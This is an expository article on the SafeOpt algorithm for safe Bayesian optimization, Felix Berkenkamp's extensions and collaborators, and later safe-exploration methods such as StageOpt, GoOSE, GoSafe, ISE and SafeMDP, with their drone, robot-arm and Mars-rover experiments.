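# Felix Berkenkamp's students and collaborators, and the research that built on SafeOpt

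## SafeOpt, Berkenkamp's version of it, and the people who worked with him

SafeOpt is an algorithm for tuning a system by trial and error when some settings are dangerous to try. An engineer tuning a drone's flight controller, for example, wants the settings that make it fly best, but bad settings make it crash, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which settings are bad. SafeOpt starts from a setting the engineer knows to be safe, fits a statistical model to the trial results, and tries a new setting only if it is very likely, under the model, to stay within the safety limit. Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), with medical treatment, recommender systems and robots in mind.

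Felix Berkenkamp, a doctoral student of Krause's at ETH Zurich, continued the work on SafeOpt. With Krause and Angela Schoellig of the University of Toronto, he ran it on a real robot for the first time and extended it to systems with several separate safety limits. He later applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act and each action changes the state of the system it controls.

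### How SafeOpt works

Every trial on a real machine takes time and causes wear, while computation is cheap. Bayesian optimization exploits the difference: it models the unknown function statistically and uses the model to choose each trial. The usual model is a Gaussian process (GP). At every setting x, tried or untried, a GP gives a predicted value (the mean) and a standard deviation, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that the user chooses and that states how closely the values at two settings should resemble each other. If y is the list of measurements so far, then

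mean(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, kₓ holds those between x and each tried setting, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. With the usual kernels, the standard deviation is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

SafeOpt turns these two numbers into a confidence interval, mean ± β × standard deviation, and assumes the true value lies inside it. The safety argument depends on β, because if β is too small, the interval can miss the true value and the algorithm may run a dangerous trial. If β is too large, the intervals are so wide that the algorithm hardly moves from its starting point. To choose a β that provably works, the user needs an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complex the function is relative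 to the chosen kernel.

The user also has to supply a finite list of candidate settings, a safe seed (one or more settings known to be safe before learning starts), and a Lipschitz constant L (an upper limit on how fast the function can change as the setting changes).

The algorithm begins each step by updating the safe set, the settings it currently certifies as safe. If the interval at a certified setting has lower end l, the function's value at a distance d from that setting is at least l − L·d, because the function cannot change faster than L. Every setting where this bound reaches the safety limit joins the safe set. The algorithm then looks inside the safe set for expanders and maximizers. An expander is a setting whose trial could certify further settings if the result came out at the upper end of its interval. A maximizer is a setting that could still be the best, because the upper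 end of its interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. The algorithm tests the expander or maximizer with the widest interval, adds the result to the GP and starts again.

For example, in one dimension, suppose the safety limit is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the lower end of the interval at x = 0.3 is 0.4. The function needs a distance of at least 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 to fall to the limit, so this bound certifies every point from 0.1 to 0.5 as safe. Suppose the upper end at x = 0.5, the edge of the safe set, is 0.6. This point is an expander because a trial that confirmed a value of 0.6 there would certify points up to 0.5 + 0.6 / 2 = 0.8. It is also a maximizer if no lower end in the safe set exceeds 0.6. If the trial instead raises the lower end at 0.5 to only 0.2, the safe set grows only to 0.6.

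SafeOpt also tests expanders, unlike a simpler method that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper confidence bound. Sui and colleagues compared the two on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 different safe seeds for each function. The simpler method sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, because its rule doesn't favor testing mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, and better settings can lie beyond that edge. SafeOpt ended closer to the optimum on average. On recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries (351 stimulations, 126 electrode configurations), a standard Bayesian optimization method with no safety rule soon chose a configuration below the safety limit, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach.

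The theorem in the 2015 paper gives two guarantees, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. No trial falls below the safety limit, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm's best setting comes within a chosen accuracy ε of the safely reachable optimum. The safely reachable optimum is the best setting that can be reached from the seed by testing only certified settings, and it may be worse than the true optimum. If the true optimum lies on the far side of a dangerous region, SafeOpt will never find it, and neither will any other method that has only the same information and takes no risks.

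### What Berkenkamp changed

The original SafeOpt uses one function for both performance and safety, so a trial is safe if performance stays above a threshold. In robotics the two often conflict, since the shortest path may pass close to an obstacle. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) therefore separated them in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*. (The first version went online in February 2016, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the final one online in June 2021 and in its 2023 volume.) Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), maximizes a performance function f subject to any number of safety functions g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which must stay at or above zero. One of these might return the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial.

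Each trial now measures every function, and a setting enters the safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz test for every safety function. The maximizers depend on f alone and the expanders on the safety functions. Among these settings, the algorithm tests the one with the widest confidence interval for any function. To extend the 2015 proof to this case, Berkenkamp and colleagues treated all the functions as a single function with an extra input, an index that identifies the function. One GP then models them all, and its kernel can express correlations between functions, such as performance and one of the safety functions. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues later adopted this model with several constraints for StageOpt, which expands the safe set before optimizing.

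The second addition is contexts, which are variables that affect the outcome but that the algorithm does not choose, such as the battery level, the weather or the task a user sets. The GP gets a second kernel that measures how similar two contexts are, and the product of the two kernels determines how much the algorithm can infer about one context from a result in another. In the paper's illustration, six trials in one context were enough to certify settings in a second, untried context. With contexts, the safety proof also has to assume that every context that comes up has at least one certified setting. If a context has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

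The third change drops the Lipschitz constant, which makes the method easier to use but weakens the theory. Engineers seldom know this constant. A value that is too high makes the search needlessly conservative, and one that is too low lets unsafe settings through. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015), a paper for a 2016 robotics conference, instead certifies a setting whenever the lower end of its own confidence interval clears the limit. Sui and colleagues had already remarked that this works in practice. The paper also redefines an expander without the constant. It adds to the data a made-up result at the upper end of a setting's interval, recomputes the GP, and counts the setting as an expander if any new setting can then be certified.

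Doing this for the whole safe set would be slow, but the algorithm only tests the setting with the widest interval. It can therefore go through the candidates from widest to narrowest, skip any with narrower intervals than the widest maximizer, and stop at the first expander.

The theorems do not cover all these versions equally. For SafeOpt-MC with a Lipschitz constant, with or without contexts, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove both safety and convergence to the safely reachable optimum. For the version without the constant they prove safety alone, and find it "difficult to prove" that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. Both results require

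β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where B is the upper bound for the RKHS norm, σ now bounds the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the function. (In the paper's notation this quantity is the square root of β.) Such a β can be too cautious for real experiments, the paper concedes, and it suggests a constant instead, which roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial and no longer the chance over the whole run. The drone experiments used the version without a Lipschitz constant, and where the paper gives a value for β it is 2. No theorem in the paper covers that combination, a gap that later critics took up.

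### The quadrotor experiments

The test system was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial drone with four rotors, and overhead cameras tracked its position. Its built-in controller was proprietary, so the researchers had no accurate model of the drone. For the conference paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a simple control law, which set how hard the drone reacts to position errors and how strongly it damps its own speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and a cost function added up its errors and control effort. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed markedly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but performed poorly.

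The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. They fixed the kernel beforehand, assuming that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 can alter performance a great deal. In other uses of GPs, people usually fit the kernel to the data during the run, but this can produce intervals that miss the true function. In 30 experiments the algorithm tested no unsafe setting and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary Bayesian optimization method would have started with the combination the GP was most uncertain about, which was in a corner of the range where the drone is unstable.

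This demonstration used one machine. Its 30 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten even if the trials were independent, which they are not.

The journal version also reports a run that did fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues switched to a nonlinear controller with two other parameters, a time constant (lower means more aggressive) and a damping ratio, and scored each trial by how closely the drone followed its target position. At first they based the safety limit on this score alone. The algorithm moved towards ever more aggressive settings, which scored better, until the drone had a serious crash and the researchers broke off the run. Aggressive settings amplify measurement noise, but the score did not reflect this. The earlier cost function had penalized control effort, which had kept the search away from such settings more or less by accident.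 Another problem was that performance drops abruptly at the point where the drone starts to crash, which violates the smoothness assumption of the GP's kernel.

A drone about to lose control tends to oscillate, so the researchers then added a second safety function that required the drone's angular velocity to stay below 0.5 radians per second. That left little room, because the manoeuvre is hard to fly at less than 0.4. The limit kept the algorithm out of the dangerous region. The algorithm instead raised the damping ratio, which allowed a slightly lower time constant and better tracking within the limit.

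In a further experiment, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second, with limits on angular velocity and average tracking error (0.2 metres). Every setting the algorithm tested stayed within both limits. The researchers then made speed a context and raised it step by step to the highest value at which the GP, using data from slower flights, still certified some setting as safe. The tracking limit kept them from going above 1.8 metres per second. The best settings changed as the speed rose, because the aggressive ones that worked well at low speed became unsafe at high speed, where the drone's motors could no longer keep up.

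### The kind of safety at issue

Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), names two main sources of unsafe behaviour, citing a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. In the first case, the designers know how to measure safety but do not know the environment, so they cannot tell in advance which actions are safe. In the second, they lack a correct statement of the objective, so the system would behave in an undesirable, unfair or unethical way even with a perfect model of the environment. The thesis studies only the unknown environment, "since it is more tractable to analyze". Berkenkamp wrote it with support from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), a programme for doctoral students concerned with the long-term effects of AI.

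Because of that choice, SafeOpt and its descendants can guarantee only that a measured quantity stays above a threshold. People have to make sure that it is the right quantity. The drone crash shows that these two problems are harder to separate than the definition suggests. The environment was unknown, as the thesis assumes, but much of the trouble was that the researchers had written a safety function that did not measure safety. They noticed because the drone fell, and they could fix the function because they knew what a failing drone looks like.

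### Students, co-authors and colleagues

Only some of the researchers often described as Berkenkamp's students were his students, and only in a limited sense. Krause and Schoellig were his advisors. In his thesis acknowledgments, Berkenkamp thanks eight master's students he worked with at ETH, all of whom went on to publish. They include Torsten Koller, Spencer Richards and Riccardo Moriconi. Moriconi contributed to the work on proving that a learned system is stable, and Koller and Joschka Boedecker helped develop the part of the thesis on planning safely several steps ahead.

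Matteo Turchetta was a co-author and, according to the thesis, contributed to large parts of the work, including both chapters on reinforcement learning with a learned model, where the stability guarantees appear. Sebastian Curi and Johannes Kirschner were colleagues in Krause's group. Berkenkamp's collaborators outside ETH included Alonso Marco and Rikky Duivenvoorden.

After his doctorate, Berkenkamp moved to the engineering company Bosch. An April 2024 copy of his Bosch staff page lists him as a research scientist working on reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimization and safe exploration. He co-authored work there with Alessandro Bottero and Carlos Luis, of Bosch and the Technical University of Darmstadt. He and Bottero worked on a version of safe exploration that chooses each trial by how much it should reveal about which settings are safe.

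## Later algorithms for choosing which safe setting to test next

SafeOpt always tests the expander or maximizer with the widest confidence interval. Later researchers kept the intervals and the safe set but saw several weaknesses in this rule. It compares uncertainties that may be in different units, wastes trials on settings irrelevant to the goal, never leaves the region around the safe seed, and assumes that the most uncertain trial is the most useful. Each algorithm below addresses one of these weaknesses. Their guarantees still depend on a known bound for the RKHS norm, but in several experiments the researchers simply set β to 2 or 3.

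### StageOpt: expand first, then optimize

When performance and safety are separate functions, SafeOpt compares their interval widths, which depend on the units used. For example, if a robot hand's intervals were 50 newtons wide for grip force and 2 degrees wide for temperature, SafeOpt would treat the force as more uncertain. If the engineer recorded the force in kilonewtons, its interval would be 0.05 wide, and SafeOpt would treat the temperature as more uncertain.

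StageOpt, published in 2018 by SafeOpt's first author, Sui, and colleagues, avoids this comparison between performance and safety by splitting the run into two stages. In the first stage it tests only expanders, picking the one with the widest interval for any safety function, so it still compares intervals across safety functions when there are several. In the second it applies ordinary Bayesian optimization inside the certified set, testing the setting whose performance interval has the highest upper end. Sui and colleagues proved that the first stage certifies everything safely reachable, up to an accuracy ε, and that the second comes within a chosen accuracy of the best setting in that set.

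The split also allows a different kind of measurement in each stage. In a clinical trial, doctors could first ask only whether a stimulation is comfortable, and start measuring its benefit later. The second stage can also use preferences, where a patient says which of two treatments was better instead of giving a score.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 random combinations of performance and safety functions on a 25-by-25 grid. They gave the safety functions a tenth of the performance function's amplitude because StageOpt is meant for problems where the scales differ. They ran both algorithms for 100 steps from each of 10 safe seeds. They used Berkenkamp's version without the Lipschitz constant. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, but the advantage was modest, and the two performed similarly with a single safety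 function.

They also used StageOpt to find patterns of electrical spinal cord stimulation that would help a patient paralysed in all four limbs to grip. The patient went through 564 trials over 10 weeks. A preference-based version of the algorithm chose which of the 32 electrode channels to use and how to use them, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

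One patient can show that the procedure is workable with a person over many weeks. The case gives little evidence of how often the method would harm other patients, whose safe regions may differ. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. Ten weeks of gripping exercises might strengthen a grip by themselves, and the method assumes, as Sui and colleagues point out, that the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve over time. A study that returned to the physicians' pattern at the end, or alternated between that pattern and the algorithm's, could have separated these effects.

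### GoOSE: learn only about settings that matter

Mapping the whole safe region first takes unnecessary tests if the best setting lies in the middle of it. A user who has to stop early then knows much more about the region's edge than about the best setting. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this problem with GoOSE ("Goal Oriented Safe Exploration"), an add-on for any existing optimizer, including one that does not account for safety.

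GoOSE keeps two sets. One is the usual safe set, based on the lower ends of the confidence intervals. The other, the optimistic set, is larger and contains every setting that might still turn out to be safe. It is based on the upper ends: if u is the upper end at a certified setting and L the Lipschitz constant, a setting at distance d belongs to the optimistic set when u − L·d − ε is at least zero. GoOSE applies this test repeatedly, so that settings it has just added can bring in others. A run then goes as follows:

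1. The optimizer suggests a setting from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is in the safe set, the system tests it and the optimizer receives the result.
3. If it is not, GoOSE ranks the settings whose safety is undecided, for example by the length of the path from each to the suggestion. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a single safe trial could certify, and runs the most uncertain trial that could do so.
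4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it can certify the suggestion, which the system then tests, or until the suggestion drops out of the optimistic set. In that case the optimizer has to suggest something else.

If the seed is at 0.3 and the optimizer suggests 0.7, GoOSE works rightward and ignores the left edge of the safe set, where SafeOpt might use half its trials. The user's choice of ranking affects only speed. Turchetta and colleagues prove that under any ranking, every trial is safe with high probability and the number of safety trials stays within the bound for exploring the whole region. GoOSE comes near that bound only if the optimizer's suggestions require that many trials.

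The researchers paired GoOSE with a standard optimizer and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two. GoOSE needed fewer trials to come close to the safely reachable optimum. The difference was larger in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer edge to explore. These tests favour GoOSE because they used the same function to measure performance and safety. Performance near the true edge of the safe region is therefore close to the lowest permitted value, so trials there rarely help the optimization.

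Turchetta and colleagues also tested GoOSE on finding safe routes through grids, where a robot can only move to a neighbouring square. On 800 artificial maps, it found a first safe path with about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP, an earlier extension of SafeOpt to such environments. They then simulated a Mars rover on elevation data from 16 real locations, with slopes of more than 25 degrees off limits. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP, and SEO, a competing method by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, needed 38%. SEO's exploration required far less driving (0.7% of SafeMDP's, against 12.7% for GoOSE), but it took more than ten times as long as GoOSE to compute each step and cannot guarantee finding a path where one exists. The better choice for a real rover would depend on whether driving or measuring is more limited.

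König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, adapted GoOSE to a rotating drive of the kind used in semiconductor and medical equipment. The drive needs retuning whenever its load changes or its parts wear, so they added a "task parameter" for these conditions, much like Berkenkamp's contexts. They required at least one known safe controller for every task. They certified settings as safe using only the confidence intervals. To judge what a trial might reveal, they replaced GoOSE's Lipschitz constant with the GP's estimate of the function's slope.

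In 10 simulated runs, the adapted GoOSE tuned three controller parameters under limits on vibration and tracking error. It took 35.5 trials on average to converge, about twice the 18 needed by a constrained Bayesian optimization method that allows unsafe trials. Both methods reached the same accuracy. GoOSE never broke the limits, but the faster method did, sometimes by a wide margin. König and colleagues then demonstrated the adapted GoOSE on a real drive.

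### GoSafe and GoSafeOpt: reach separate safe regions

Like SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE can only explore the region connected to the seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets around this limit by using information that SafeOpt ignores. SafeOpt uses only the setting tested and the resulting score, but a trial on a robot lasts for some time, and a computer can monitor it and take over before anything breaks.

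Interrupting a trial helps only if another controller can still rescue the robot from its current state. GoSafe therefore learns which controller settings are safe from which starting states. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt from the normal starting state, then varies the starting state too, collecting states and a backup controller for each. It tries settings outside the safe set only after these steps. If the robot's state reaches the edge of the region with known backups, a backup takes over and GoSafe marks the setting as failed, at least until it has learned more backups. If the trial finishes without an intervention, the new setting counts as safe and becomes the starting point for another round of SafeOpt.

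The test was a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally and has to balance a pole on its end. GoSafe ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to learn backups before it began the global search. It found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A constrained optimizer that accepts failures found a similar controller in two runs, one with 28 trials and 10 failures and the other with 18 trials and 7 failures. GoSafe's gain over SafeOpt was small and took well over 100 extra trials, which is worthwhile only if there is reason to expect a much better controller elsewhere.

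GoSafe also scales badly. Learning backups takes a separate experiment for every combination of setting and starting state, and the engineer must be able to put the robot into each of those states. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removed this stage. If the robot's future depends only on its present state and its controller, then the controller used in a safe run is safe from every state the robot passed through. Each ordinary trial therefore yields many backups without extra experiments. This reasoning requires a safety function that records the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. It would fail for a limit on accumulated damage, since two stretches of a run can each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

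The trigger for the backup works as follows. At each check, GoSafeOpt compares the robot's current state x with the states stored from safe runs. It lets the trial continue if there is at least one stored state xₛ, with its controller aₛ, that satisfies the following condition for all the safety functions at once:

l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

where l(aₛ) is the lower end of the confidence interval for that controller's safety, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no stored pair passes, the stored controller with the largest remaining margin takes over. With l(aₛ) = 0.5, Lₓ = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, for example, the trial may continue as long as the robot stays within 0.2 of the stored state.

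Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In simulation, they tuned two parameters of a controller that moves the hand to a target, in 20 runs of 200 trials. A grid search had shown that the safe settings form separate regions. SafeOpt never improved on its starting setting, which was already close to the best in its region, while GoSafeOpt found other regions and much better controllers. GoSafeOpt's average safety rate was 99.9%, against SafeOpt's 100%. The failures happened during ordinary safe exploration in a newly found region, not during the global search. The researchers suspect that the safety function is not smooth in that region.

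The real arm had to follow a path around a wall, with three parameters to tune. GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger problems, each had three runs of 50 trials, and neither violated the safety limit. In one of GoSafeOpt's global trials, the arm headed for the wall and the backup steered it away. GoSafeOpt ended with considerably better controllers, but nobody knows whether they lay in a separate region. The researchers started the global search after 20 trials without waiting for the local search to finish, so GoSafeOpt may have reached controllers that SafeOptSwarm would also have found with more trials. Their optimality proof does not cover this shortcut.

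### Too many settings for a grid

All versions of SafeOpt that work through a list of candidate settings need much more computation as the number of parameters grows, because they compute a confidence interval for every candidate at each step. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion. A coarser grid would reduce the computation but may leave gaps too wide for the safe set to expand across.

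Rikky Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 with SafeOptSwarm. It uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate points moves through the continuous space towards the best places found so far. This saves computation, which is also why König and colleagues used a swarm, but SafeOptSwarm is not guaranteed to explore everything it could safely reach. LineBO, which Johannes Kirschner and colleagues published in 2019, picks a random line through the space at each step and searches only along that line.

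### ISE: choose the most informative trial

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) introduced ISE, a method that needs neither the grid nor the Lipschitz constant. They also questioned the assumption behind SafeOpt and StageOpt that the best trial is the one with the most uncertain result. Expanding the safe set depends on how much a trial would reveal about the safety of *other* settings, which ISE measures directly.

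For any setting z, the GP gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

expresses how undecided the question is. It is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when p is one half, and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. The information that a trial at x gives about z is the entropy now minus the entropy to expect after the trial, averaged over all possible results. ISE picks

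next x = the x in the safe set that maximizes [ the maximum over all z of information(x; z) ]

so it searches for the best pair: a safe setting to test and another setting, anywhere in the space, about whose safety that test would reveal the most.

The average over all possible results has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replaced the entropy with an approximation:

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp( −(m/s)² / (π ln 2) )

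where m is the GP's mean at z, measured from the safety limit, and s its standard deviation. If the mean lies two standard deviations from the limit, this gives about 0.110, and the exact value is 0.109. With the approximation, the average has a closed form. For a z whose mean lies exactly on the limit, it depends on only three things: the correlation between the values at x and z, the uncertainty at x and the measurement noise. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the variance at x is 1. With a noise variance of 0.01, the trial yields about 0.26 of the 0.693 in question. With a noise variance of 1, it yields only 0.11. SafeOpt's rule would rate the two trials as equally good, because it looks only at the uncertainty at x.

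Bottero and colleagues ran ISE and the expansion stage of StageOpt on 100 random functions of two variables. For every Lipschitz constant they tried, ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt, whose results varied strongly with the constant. If the constant was too low, almost every setting counted as an expander and StageOpt wasted trials far from the edge of the safe region, while a constant that was too high could leave no expanders. But Berkenkamp's rule for finding expanders without a Lipschitz constant did about as well as ISE, so much of ISE's advantage over StageOpt came from dropping the constant.

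ISE outperformed the other methods more clearly where noise was uneven. In experiments with nine and ten dimensions, the researchers made measurements much noisier in one half of the space than in the other. They combined ISE with LineBO to keep the search manageable, because ISE has to search for x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. The methods that ignore noise stayed closer to the seed and found worse settings.

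ISE only explores. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) added optimization. Their ISE-BO also computes how much information a trial at each safe setting would give about the best value within the safe set, and it tests the setting where either this quantity or ISE's original one is largest. Both are amounts of information, so comparing them is more natural than comparing widths, as SafeOpt does. But Bottero and colleagues say the comparison works best when performance and safety share the same scale, a dependence StageOpt was meant to remove.

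In 2022, Bottero and colleagues had shown that if the safe set stops growing, ISE eventually removes almost all uncertainty inside it, but not that the set would grow as far as it should. The 2024 paper first defines how far that is without using a Lipschitz constant. The definition starts from the seed and adds every setting that a GP would certify after learning the known safe part to accuracy ε, whichever measurements it had learned from, provided that its intervals contain the true function. Repeating this step gives the largest reachable safe set. The paper then proves that, with high probability, ISE certifies this whole set in a finite number of trials, and that a slightly simplified form of ISE-BO also determines the best value in it to any chosen accuracy. Both proofs assume a finite list of settings, so they do not cover the continuous spaces for which the method was designed.

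ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally on 50 pairs of random functions and on a simulated rotary pendulum, with similar rates of safety violations. ISE-BO did better when noise was uneven, in four and six dimensions, and on a function with a narrow passage where the safety value nearly reaches the limit. SafeOpt got through that passage quickly only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant.

Bottero and colleagues cite a similar 2023 method for plasma medicine by Kimberly Chan, Joel Paulson and Ali Mesbah. It finds the most promising setting, even outside the safe set, and then tests an uncertain safe setting near the closest part of the safe set's edge, an approach similar to GoOSE's. Bottero and colleagues also describe ITL, which Jonas Hübotter, Sukhija, Krause and others developed independently in 2024. ITL chooses trials in one set of settings to learn the function's values in another.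 It becomes a safe optimizer if the trials must come from the safe set and the targets are only the settings that could still be the best.

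## Safe exploration when actions change the state of a system

SafeOpt and most of its successors assume that an engineer resets the robot before each trial, so only the data carry over. Nobody can reset a rover on Mars. It can drive down into a crater in small steps, each of them safe, and end up where every way out is too steep to climb. In reinforcement learning, the learner must therefore check before each action both that the action is safe and that it will have a safe way back.

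### SafeMDP: no entry without an exit

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state comes next. In the paper's setting, there are finitely many states, and the agent knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. A GP models each state's safety value, which must stay above a threshold, and the agent can measure this value only in the states it visits.

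Their algorithm, SafeMDP, admits a new state only if it passes three tests:

- **Safe:** the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz constant certify the state, as in SafeOpt.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads to it from a state already admitted.
- **Returnable:** a path through certified states leads from it back to the states already admitted.

Suppose a rover at A can roll down to B, and the only way back from B to A runs through C. SafeMDP lets the rover go to B only once the GP certifies both B and C as safe. Among the admitted states, SafeMDP picks the most uncertain expander, and the rover drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has certified everything it could safely reach, up to an accuracy ε.

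The requirement that an agent be able to return is older than SafeMDP. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) simulated a Mars rover that had to keep a high probability of being able to return, while a rover without this rule quickly got stuck in a crater. Their method solves a large optimization problem at every step, and their map had squares 20 metres wide. SafeMDP needs less computation because it handles safety and reachability separately, and Turchetta and colleagues could use squares one metre wide.

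They tested it on elevation data for a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars that included a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. The simulated rover could handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to leave a margin. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since a slope that is safe to descend may be too steep to climb. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

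SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The researchers also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover moving at random. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

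These comparisons show why the rover needs both tests, but they come from one map and one starting point. The researchers also had to tune the GP's kernel to get both safety and reasonable progress on this grid, and that tuning would be harder on unmapped ground. They set β to 2 instead of the much larger value in the proof. The paper's interval is the mean ± √β standard deviations, so the multiplier was about 1.4. Even if the GP were exactly right, a move barely certified as safe would have about an 8% chance of being unsafe.

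SafeMDP maps the safe area but does not try to maximize reward. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) tested it on a similar Mars task with rewards, it collected 34% of the reward that an agent with full knowledge of the terrain and rewards would get. The paper's own method, SNO-MDP, collected more. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, addressed another gap, environments where safe places become unsafe over time. A return path certified as safe may later become unsafe, so their algorithm plans for the worst case to keep as many safe states as possible.

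*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the rover test. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, a method called CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as its baseline. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while the baseline took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The grid has 1,600 squares, which is still a small state space for robotics.

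### A controller that leads back by itself

A computer can search a grid for a return path if it knows where every move leads. But a robot arm or a car has continuous states, and its dynamics (how the next state depends on the current state and action) are partly unknown. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for a region of attraction, a set of states from which the controller itself always brings the system back to its target state.

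Their tool is a Lyapunov function v, which resembles energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Take all states where v is at most some level c. If the controller lowers v at every step from every one of these states, the system can never leave the set, and it eventually settles at the target, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. With unknown dynamics nobody can check this directly, so the researchers fit a GP to the dynamics and require v to fall even in the worst case within the confidence interval. They check the following condition at points x on a grid:

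v(mean(x)) + L_v · β · σ(x) < v(x) − L_Δ · τ

Here mean(x) is the predicted next state under the controller, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and L_v limits how fast v can change from one state to another. The left side is the highest value v could plausibly take after the step. On the right, τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_Δ limits how much the one-step change in v can vary between neighbouring states. If the condition holds at every grid point in the set, the whole set, including the states between the points, belongs to the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

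For example, let v(x) be 0.50 and v at the predicted next state be 0.40, with L_v = 1, β = 2, L_Δ = 3 and τ = 0.01. If σ(x) is 0.02, the left side is 0.44 and the right side is 0.47, so the point passes. If σ(x) is 0.04, the left side rises to 0.48 and the point fails until more data reduce σ(x). A coarser grid with τ = 0.03 would lower the right side to 0.41, and the point would fail at both values of σ(x).

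*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had already used this approach to map the region for a fixed controller. The 2017 algorithm also improves the controller. It may try an action the controller would not choose, as long as the worst-case next state still has v ≤ c, because the controller can take over from there. Among all such state-action pairs, it picks the one with the widest interval, adds the result to the GP, updates the controller and computes a new, ideally larger region. If an update shrinks the region, the algorithm can go back to the previous controller.

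The researchers tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole balanced upright by a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. They started from a model with too low a mass and no friction, and the controller based on it was safe only within a small region. After 50 data points, a neural network controller had a much larger region certified as safe, which lay inside the true safe region, and it brought the pole upright far better than the first controller. The pendulum never fell during learning.

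Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm explores as far as is safely possible. The version they ran lacks that guarantee because finding the controller with the largest region is intractable, so they approximated it. They write that this version keeps the safety guarantee, but they fixed β at 2, as in the drone experiments. With that value, the confidence bounds cover each state separately, while the theorem needs them to cover all states at once.

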